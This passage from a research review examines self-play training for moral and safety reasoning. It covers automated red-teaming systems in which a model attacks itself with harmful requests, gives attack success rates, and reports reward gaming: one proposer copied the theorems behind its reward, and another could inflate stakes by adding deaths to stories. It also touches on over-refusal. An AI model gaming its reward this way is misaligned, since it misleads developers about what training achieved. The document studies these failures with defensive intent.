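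An improving solver can therefore push a proposer to keep changing its approach, but this probably isn't enough on its own. R-Zero's solver was also improving, and the questions from R-Zero's proposer still narrowed. One likely reason for the difference is that Self-RedTeam gives its attacker a new subject with every seed and rewards it for staying on that subject.

### What a game about harm leaves out

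Liu and colleagues support their method with a short proof. The proof assumes that an unsafe response gives the defender a reward of −1, any safe response gives at least 0, and refusing is always safe. If the two roles reach an equilibrium, no request can produce an unsafe response. If one could, the attacker would send it every time, and the defender would get −1 when it could do better by refusing everything.

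The result covers every possible request, including kinds nobody thought of, so a similar guarantee for rare moral situations would be valuable. But in a dilemma, refusing is often unsafe. For example, a doctor who refuses to choose which of two patients gets the only ventilator may lose both.

The proof also assumes the defender gives one fixed response to each request. If a safe, helpful response earns 0.5, a defender that fails once in 1,000 attempts still averages 0.4985, far more than it would earn by refusing. A rare failure could therefore persist even at equilibrium.

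The reward also does little for moral questions that are not about harmful requests. Suppose each part of the reward is worth 1 point, ignoring the attacker's bonus for keeping to the seed:

| Request and response | Defender | Attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Violent man looking for his former wife, solver refuses | 2 | −2 |
| Violent man looking for his former wife, solver finds her | −2 | 2 |
| Ventilator case, solver picks either patient | 2 | −2 |
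| Ventilator case, solver declines to answer | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the classifier labels the man's request harmful and the ventilator question harmless. If so, the game suits the first case well. The attacker gets the most reward when the defender always fails, whereas Absolute Zero's proposer would get none in that situation. Because the subject comes from a seed, the attacker can't drop it when the defender usually refuses, so it has to look for a version of the story that the defender is less likely to refuse.

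In the ventilator case, the game can teach the solver to answer but not how to choose. The same is true for the nurse whose colleague is also her landlord and the crew member who wrote the rules for rationing a drug. Questions of loyalty, fairness or conflicting duties rarely have an answer that a harm classifier would flag, so an attacker that wrote them would almost always lose and would learn to stop writing them.

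Liu and colleagues also report that when one model played both roles, the attacker sometimes refused to write harmful requests. They welcome this as an emergent safeguard, but it is a drawback for coverage. If value training made a proposer more reluctant to describe terrible acts, the gravest cases could disappear from its curriculum as its values improved.

### Returning to past failures

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a memory. Their system, Safety Self-Play, starts from 5,000 harmful goals, and one model again plays both attacker and defender. A judge scores each response from 1 for a safe refusal or redirection to 5 for full compliance. The attacker earns (score − 1)/4 and the defender earns (5 − score)/4, so the two rewards add up to 1.

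If either role earns less than 0.5, the system stores the goal or the request on which it failed. It later replays stored items in order of priority:

(1 − r) + √2 × √(ln N / (n + 1))

Here r is the latest reward on the item, N is the number of items in that role's store and n is how often the system has replayed this item. The first term raises the priority of bad failures, and the second raises the priority of items the system has rarely replayed. Each store settled at about 80 items. At that size, the second term is about 2.96 for an item never replayed and 2.09 for one replayed once. The first term can differ by at most 0.5 between stored items, so the system always replays a new failure before one it has already replayed, however serious the older one is.

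Six kinds of attack succeeded between 39% and 95% of the time against an undefended 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training, they succeeded between 1.3% and 3.0% of the time. The range was 4.3% to 5.8% without replay and 3.5% to 4.8% with random replay, so revisiting failures helped, and so did choosing which ones to revisit. The trained model refused 25% of the safe requests in a test of overcaution, fewer than with any of the four other defences tested. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 79.5 to 72.6.

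The memory suits failures that persist, but it would do little for one that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. If the solver helped the violent man and the system stored his request, the solver would almost certainly refuse at the next replay. The system would then replace the old reward with one above 0.5 and remove the request from the store. The threshold is also lenient, because a response scored 3 earns the defender exactly 0.5 and counts as resolved, while the final tests count the same score as a successful attack.

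Wang and colleagues conclude that self-play is enough to produce diverse attacks, because their system's attacks scored about as high on diversity as those of a system explicitly rewarded for it. But their measure compares wording, and similar measures failed to detect the narrowing in self-play on mathematics. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the starting goals and the base model influence how diverse the attacks are. All 5,000 goals are harmful, so the system is even less likely than Self-RedTeam to produce a question about fairness or loyalty.

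### Self-written prompts for general requests

In 2024, before any of these other runs, Ye and colleagues had a language model write new prompts during ordinary preference training. Their system, eva, began with 10,000 prompts, mostly from people. It drew prompts at random, weighted toward those with higher estimated regret, and rewrote them to be more demanding or to cover related topics.

The choice of prompts affected how much the model improved. After a first round of training, the model won 51.6% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, the set of 500 difficult prompts. A second round raised this to 60.1% with eva and to 57.5% when regret played no part in choosing which prompts to rewrite. Favouring prompts with the lowest estimated regret gave only 52.3%. Training on the selected prompts without rewriting them gave 55.3%, so the new prompts contributed a good part of eva's gain. A fresh batch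 of mostly human-written prompts gave 59.8%, almost the same as eva.

Over successive rounds the prompts became more complex, and their subjects shifted toward mathematics and programming. Ye and colleagues regard this as a useful curriculum, and the model did improve at both. The shift is a concern for value training because answers to a mathematics problem can differ sharply in quality, while a reward model may give several polite answers to a moral question much the same score. If so, a proposer that chooses among all subjects would tend to move away from ethics before it narrowed the range of moral problems it set.

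Eva used a formula to choose which prompts to rewrite and fixed instructions to rewrite them, so the model was not trained to propose better ones. Absolute Zero and R-Zero later rewarded the proposer directly. Eva also kept the reward model frozen, and Ye and colleagues warned that it might not score new prompts reliably. J-Zero has since trained the judge along with the proposer and solver. No training run on moral dilemmas has yet made either change.

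### Which parts of the loop each run had

The runs on dilemmas did not reward writing useful cases. In the two runs that did, the proposer could only write variations on requests it was given.

| Run | Subject | Source of the training cases | Reward for writing cases | Scoring of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Consistency Is Not Validity* | Moral dilemmas | Extracted from four novels, or written by a model beforehand | None | The model compares its own answers |
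| *MoralReason* | Moral dilemmas | Existing scenarios checked by people | None | Fixed labels and keywords |
| Anantaprayoon and colleagues | Moral dilemmas | Another model, beforehand | None | An outside model |
| Liu and colleagues, Self-RedTeam | Harmful requests and harmless look-alikes | The model rewrites 26,000 seeds | Success against the defender, plus keeping to the seed | A classifier |
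| Wang and colleagues, Safety Self-Play | Harmful requests | The model writes requests for 5,000 goals | Success against the defender | An outside model |
| Ye and colleagues, eva | General requests | A model rewrites prompts, starting from 10,000 | None, but a formula selects prompts with high estimated regret | A frozen reward model |

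## Steering a proposer toward rare and serious cases

The evidence on how to steer a proposer comes from mathematics, code and general requests. In those domains, quality guides and penalties for repetition can slow the narrowing of a curriculum, but they don't steer the proposer toward particular kinds of problems. The methods in this section do, and most of them use examples that people chose. The choice of examples is fairly harmless in mathematics, because people who pick different problems still agree on the answers, but in ethics it may matter more than any other part of the design.

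### Seeds in the prompt

The easiest intervention is to show the proposer some examples. Yu and colleagues took 175 instructions from an existing collection and had models write 1,000 requests under each of several conditions. Without examples, the two most varied models had Vendi scores (a measure of variety) of about 12 and 11, while the collection scored 20.0. Prompts that drew on the whole collection raised the score to 29.1, so the output was more varied than the collection. Prompts that used only one or a few examples added less variety.

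A proposer's output also tends to resemble its seeds, so one seeded from ethics textbooks would probably write more varied textbook dilemmas. The Vendi score would rise whether the added variety was in office etiquette or in famine relief, so a developer can't use it to check whether serious cases are appearing. Getting more cases like the research station probably requires including a few among the seeds, and someone has to think of them or find them in records of real incidents.

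Some cases make better seeds than others. *Question Begets Question* (2026) generated new competition problems from old ones and compared seeds by how often the starting model solved them in 16 attempts. The model improved steadily with seeds solved 8 to 15 times. With seeds solved 1 to 7 times, it improved until about halfway through training and then declined, apparently because variations on hard problems were often too hard to learn from. When the two groups were mixed, it plateaued early.

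This raises two concerns for value training. The solver would handle the case of the man looking for his former wife correctly in all 16 attempts about 98% of the time, so that case would almost never qualify as a seed. The cases the solver usually gets wrong, which a developer would most want to multiply, might also make poor seeds. The second concern may not apply to dilemmas, because a solver often fails a hard mathematics problem because it lacks a technique, but may fail a dilemma because it overlooked one fact.

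### Human examples for both roles

R-Few, which Yu, Liang and colleagues built on R-Zero, uses human examples throughout training. (This is a different team from the one that ran the seed experiment.) Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt contains between zero and five examples drawn at random from a human-derived pool, so it can sometimes invent more freely. The solver trains on the same pool and the generated questions, with extra weight on the human examples.

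R-Few puts a few examples in each prompt, drawn from a pool of 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions, or roughly 2,300 and 11,600 examples. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average on nine benchmarks was 53.7 for R-Zero, 55.1 for R-Few with the smaller pool and 56.7 with the larger. A model trained on the full collection averaged 56.0. The length and variety of wording of R-Few's questions also stayed stable. The variety of R-Zero's questions fell by almost half in the first 50 training steps and then seemed to recover, but only because the questions had become much longer.

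The team also drew the human examples from one subject at a time. Examples from a subject usually helped most with that subject, with some spillover between related subjects such as business and economics. The team presents this as a way to control how a model develops, while Mishra describes it as a bias toward the topics people happened to pick. Both descriptions are fair. If a moral version took its examples from hospital ethics committees, the solver would probably improve most on medical cases, and a developer could not assume that it handled cases about landlords or soldiers equally well.

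R-Few's filter would also undo some of the steering. It keeps only questions with a success rate between 30% and 70%, and it applies this rule to the human examples too. Even if someone added the violent man's request to the pool by hand, the solver would almost never train on it. The proposer might see it and write related cases, but those would have to pass the same filter.

### Rewarding tasks that move the solver the right way

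*CompassPlay* has the developer choose reference problems with good solutions. The proposer then gets more reward for a task if training on it would also improve the solver on those problems.

Testing this directly would mean training a copy of the solver on every task. CompassPlay estimates it from gradients instead. The loss on a solution measures how unlikely the solver is to write that solution. The gradient of the loss is a long list of numbers, one for each of the model's parameters, showing how the loss changes when that parameter changes. Training takes a small step against the gradient. If g is the gradient for the proposed task, r is the average gradient for the reference problems, and η is the size of the step, then a step on the task lowers the reference loss by approximately

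η × (g · r)

where g · r multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. This product also grows when g is merely large, so the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

(g · r) / (length of g × length of r)

The cosine is 1 when the task and the reference problems would change the model in the same direction, 0 when the directions are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite. For example, in a model with two parameters, the gradients (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Multiplying the first gradient by ten leaves the cosine unchanged.

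In the coding experiment, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the proposer never saw, and all the training tasks were still programs. Over three runs, the solver averaged 50.4 on mathematics and 58.4 on coding, compared with 47.7 and 56.9 under Absolute Zero's reward. The lead in mathematics was about as large as the variation between runs. Computing gradients also takes time, and with the same amount of computation the lead was at most a point on either subject, so the idea works but the gain is modest.

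A second experiment used the 3,323 Lean theorems from the work on self-guidance. The proposer saw a theorem the solver had already proved and wrote a new theorem, with the solver's proof of the original as the reference. The proposer learned to earn reward by copying. By the 75th round, 96% of the theorems eligible for reward were near-copies of the ones it had been shown. In an earlier round, 77.5% were exact copies apart from the names of theorems and variables, compared with 0.3% under a reward for difficulty alone.

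The team fixed this by multiplying the cosine by 1 minus the share of words the new theorem had in common with the original. Near-copies then fell below half a percent. Each reward was tested in a single run. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,031 theorems with the revised reward and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. With the revised reward, it had reached 2,010 after 93 rounds. A reward for novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward.

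Gradient alignment is attractive for dilemmas because nobody would have to define in advance what similar cases have in common. Having to define this is what makes a duplicate filter for dilemmas so hard to build. Suppose the reference set includes the research station case, with an answer that includes the question of who wrote the rationing rules. The proposer, which hasn't seen this case, writes one about a village in a drought where the owner of the only well drew up the water rota. If practice on the well case would make the solver more likely to notice the problem in the station case, the gradients from the two cases should partly align.

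A drawback is that the reference answers set the direction of the whole curriculum. If they give the ventilator to the younger patient, the proposer earns reward for any case that nudges the solver toward favouring the young. A panel with the opposite view could reverse this by writing opposite answers to the same cases. Because the loss covers every word of the answer, a case could also earn reward for teaching the solver to sound like the panel. The method also needs a trustworthy answer to each *proposed* problem. Python or Lean supplied those answers in these experiments, but a judge would have to supply them for moral dilemmas. The method gives no alignment reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right, so it can't help with a failure that hardly ever shows up.

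### Aiming at recorded mistakes

A proposer could also work from a record of what the solver gets wrong. Wei, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Practice*, built a system called DiagEvo that does this in mathematics:

1. The solver answers each question 12 times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. The system keeps the question if that answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes and at least 1.6 times as many as the runner-up.
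2. The solver trains on the remaining questions. A separate model, the diagnostician, then compares an attempt that disagreed with the pseudo-label with one that agreed. It finds the first step where they part and describes the cause in general terms, such as failing to check whether a solution is allowed under the original conditions.
3. A memory groups these causes by skill and counts how often each recurs. A cause is "active" until the solver's answers to questions about it agree at least 70% of the time on average. It then becomes "mastered", though a new failure can reactivate it.
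4. In the next round, some prompts ask for a question that exposes an active cause, chosen in proportion to its count. The others leave the proposer free. When the active causes account for as many failures as the first round produced, two-thirds of the prompts are targeted.

With a mixture of free and targeted prompts, an 8-billion-parameter solver averaged 72.3 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 67.8 under R-Zero. It averaged 69.5 with only free prompts and 70.1 with only targeted ones. On a map of the questions by meaning, those from free prompts covered much the same broad region in each round, while those from targeted prompts moved into new areas as the memory grew. The average score peaked in the fifth round and then slipped.

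Wei and colleagues acknowledge that "mastered" means only that the solver's answers agree with one another. In ethics, this could lead the method to train the solver to reason worse. Suppose that at the research station eight of twelve attempts apply the written rules and four notice that one of the sick people wrote them. The majority answer becomes the label, so the four better attempts count as failures. The diagnostician might record the cause as "questions established rules without sufficient reason", and the proposer would then write more cases to train that habit away.

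The vote filter wouldn't reliably remove contested dilemmas either. With two possible answers and 12 votes, only splits of 8 to 4 and 9 to 3 pass. A solver that is evenly divided over the ventilator would produce one of those splits 35% of the time, and the label would be whichever patient got more votes by chance.

The memory itself is worth keeping if people or a trusted judge decide what counts as a failure. It is the only one of these methods that could get much use out of a single rare mistake. If the solver once helped the violent man, the recorded cause might be that it accepted a stated reason for wanting someone's address without considering that person's safety. The proposer could then look for variations in which the same mistake is more common, such as a man who says he is returning a child's medicine. A developer could also enter causes from real incidents by hand. But DiagEvo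 chooses causes by how often they recur, so it would rarely choose a serious cause seen once among hundreds of minor ones unless it also weighted causes by harm.

### Who chooses the reference cases

These methods need very different amounts of human material. R-Few used thousands of examples and CompassPlay used 32. DiagEvo used no outside tasks, but its diagnostician was an existing model. In ethics, whatever that model classified as a reasoning error would shape the curriculum.

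A small reference set is easier for people to scrutinize. A panel could debate 32 dilemmas one by one, publish them with its reasons, and invite objections, but hardly anyone would read 11,600. However, each case in a small set has more influence, so a few odd choices could skew the whole curriculum. In CompassPlay, cases with larger gradients have more influence, because the method averages the gradients before comparing directions. Reference answers that the solver is unlikely to give tend to have the largest gradients, so the panel's most unusual opinions might have the most influence.

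The developer will usually choose the panel and will tend to pick people it knows how to find, such as ethicists, lawyers and its own staff. They may miss situations that a tenant, a prison nurse or someone hiding from a former husband would think of at once. Adding such people would widen the range of situations but wouldn't settle what the answers should be, and averaging the panel's answers into one direction would hide its disagreements. It seems safer to use as references only cases where independently recruited groups reach the same verdict, and to handle contested dilemmas separately, with grading that rewards a fair account of the considerations instead of a particular choice.

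That rule still favours whatever the groups have in common. A consensus among people from one country in 2026 may be wrong, and a loop that trains toward it will make the error harder to see.

### An illustration with 1,000 proposals

A developer who has decided which cases are serious might multiply the proposer's reward by each case's stakes. An example with invented numbers shows where this works and where it fails.

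Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 cases of four kinds, and each kind has a fixed chance of getting an acceptable answer. The proposer earns the learnability reward from Absolute Zero, averaged over eight attempts. Assume, as a simplification, that training then changes the number of proposals of each kind in proportion to its average reward. The stakes weight is 1 for everyday cases and 10 for grave ones.

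| Kind of case | Chance of an acceptable answer | Average reward | First 1,000 | Next 1,000, learnability | Next 1,000, learnability × stakes | Next 1,000, quotas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday and common: a friend inflates his expense claims | 0.8 | 0.20 | 790 | 867 | 720 | 250 |
| Everyday and rare: two beekeepers claim the same swarm | 0.6 | 0.40 | 50 | 110 | 91 | 250 |
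| Grave and common: a violent man looks for his former wife | 0.999 | 0.001 | 150 | 1 | 7 | 250 |
| Grave and rare: a research station rations a drug | 0.6 | 0.40 | 10 | 22 | 182 | 250 |

Using learnability alone more than doubles the number of research station cases, from 10 to 22, because the solver is still uncertain about them. It also eliminates nearly all the cases about the former wife.

Multiplying by stakes greatly increases the number of proposals like the research station case. If the solver's success rates stayed the same, a second pass would give that kind 802 of the next 1,000 proposals. The former wife case gets 7 in the first pass and then none. Raising the weight doesn't help, because it lifts the research station case just as much. Even an enormous weight would give the former wife case only 36 proposals in the first pass. Multiplying a value near zero by ten still leaves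 it near zero, and Mishra's bonus for neglected topics and selection by regret have the same limit.

Stakes weighting also creates new ways to earn reward. If a model rates the stakes, the proposer can multiply its reward by adding a death to the story about the expense claims. It would gain even more from grave cases on which the judge gives conflicting verdicts, such as the ventilator case, so the grave part of the curriculum could fill with questions that have no agreed answer.

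Quotas guarantee the number of cases. With 250 proposals about the former wife and eight attempts at each, the solver makes 2,000 attempts and fails about twice. The chance of at least one failure is 86%, compared with 5% for the 7 proposals under stakes weighting. But about 248 of the 250 proposals produce eight identical scores, which reinforcement learning can't learn from, so a quarter of the budget yields only about two useful examples.

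Developers already use quotas in simpler forms. *Tool-R0* draws a subject and several other features for each task from a distribution set by the user and puts them in the proposer's prompt, to avoid the few common patterns that general instructions to be diverse tend to produce. Anantaprayoon and colleagues fixed the share of each kind of moral dilemma in their set, defining the kinds partly by severity. Outside ethics, *Adapting a Large Language Model Crash-Severity Pipeline to Tennessee* (2026) compares random samples of road accidents with samples that contain more of the rare, severe ones. Accident records include the severity of each crash, but someone has to judge how severe a dilemma is.

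Some direct evidence suggests that equal shares help in safety training. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a small number of safety examples. They chose the safety examples either at random or in equal numbers from each category of harm, and scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 4. Without any safety examples, the average score was 2.37. With 150, it was 1.48 for random choice and 1.32 for equal shares. With 500, it was 0.64 for both. Equal shares therefore seem to matter most when safety examples are few, at least if the pool already contains every category, which isn't guaranteed when the pool is a proposer's own output.

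The same study gives a reason to keep some cases that the solver already handles well, because training on harmless material weakened the model's earlier safety behaviour. But Pham and colleagues trained the model to imitate good answers, which works even when the model would have answered well anyway. So a loop that uses reinforcement learning might need to add some imitation for the cells with near-perfect scores. Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests, so a large quota of cases about violent men could teach the solver to distrust everyone who has lost touch with a relative.

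A sensible compromise would be to set a minimum number of cases of each kind and select the rest by learnability. For cases like that of the former wife, the developer could use fewer cases with many more attempts at each, and record any failure in a memory like DiagEvo's. The developer would also have to check that independent judges agree on the answer to each case in the quota for grave cases, because otherwise the proposer could fill that quota with 250 versions of the ventilator case.

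### Checks that would expose drift

Even a well-steered proposer may drift, and the solver's training reward is unlikely to show it. Four checks would give a developer a reasonable chance of noticing the drift.

In each round, the developer should sort the proposals by kind and count each kind before and after filtering, since a filter can remove every proposal of one kind. The model that sorts the proposals should be different from the one that sets the rewards, because using the same classification for both, as Mishra does, can overstate the variety. The counts have to start with the untrained proposer because the range of proposals can narrow early. Dineen and colleagues warn that a remedy applied after the first round may come too late.

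New dilemmas should be compared with those from all past rounds, because a comparison within one batch misses old material, as Li and colleagues showed. *Consistency Is Not Validity* reports only removing exact duplicates from its synthetic dilemmas, which would leave every reworded trolley problem in place. CompassPlay's audit suggests a better start, which is to replace names with neutral labels before comparing. For dilemmas, the labels should also cover jobs, places and objects, and people should check a sample to judge whether two stories depend on the same consideration. Tracking length alongside variety also helps. In DiagEvo's comparison run without a memory, the average question grew from 46 words to 169, and apparent variety recovered only after the questions had become much longer.

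Wei and colleagues checked a sample of 200 questions per round against human-verified answers. Without the memory and the second vote filter, the share of correct pseudo-labels fell from 83% to 65% over five rounds. With both, the solver got 75% on the same final questions. For dilemmas, several people should judge each case separately. Lower agreement among them than in earlier rounds means the proposer is writing more contested cases. If they agree with one another but not with the training labels, the judge or the vote is failing. The sample must include extra grave cases, because a random 200 of the 1,000 proposals in the learnability column of the illustration would have an 80% chance of missing the one case about the former wife.

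Some serious cases should be reserved for testing and never shown to the proposer. They must stay out of its prompts, the reference set and the quotas, because CompassPlay's copied theorems show that a proposer may copy the material behind its reward if it can see it. They also shouldn't be used to choose which version of the model to keep. Wei and colleagues used a separate set of 600 questions for that choice. Anantaprayoon and colleagues held back 100 conflicts for testing, but those closely resembled the training cases, and a better set would come from another source, such as incident reports. Each case needs many attempts, since 100 cases with 30 attempts each are just enough to make a one-in-1,000 failure likely to appear. If results on these cases get worse while the cell counts hold steady, the cells are probably too coarse and the proposer has found an easy way to fill them.
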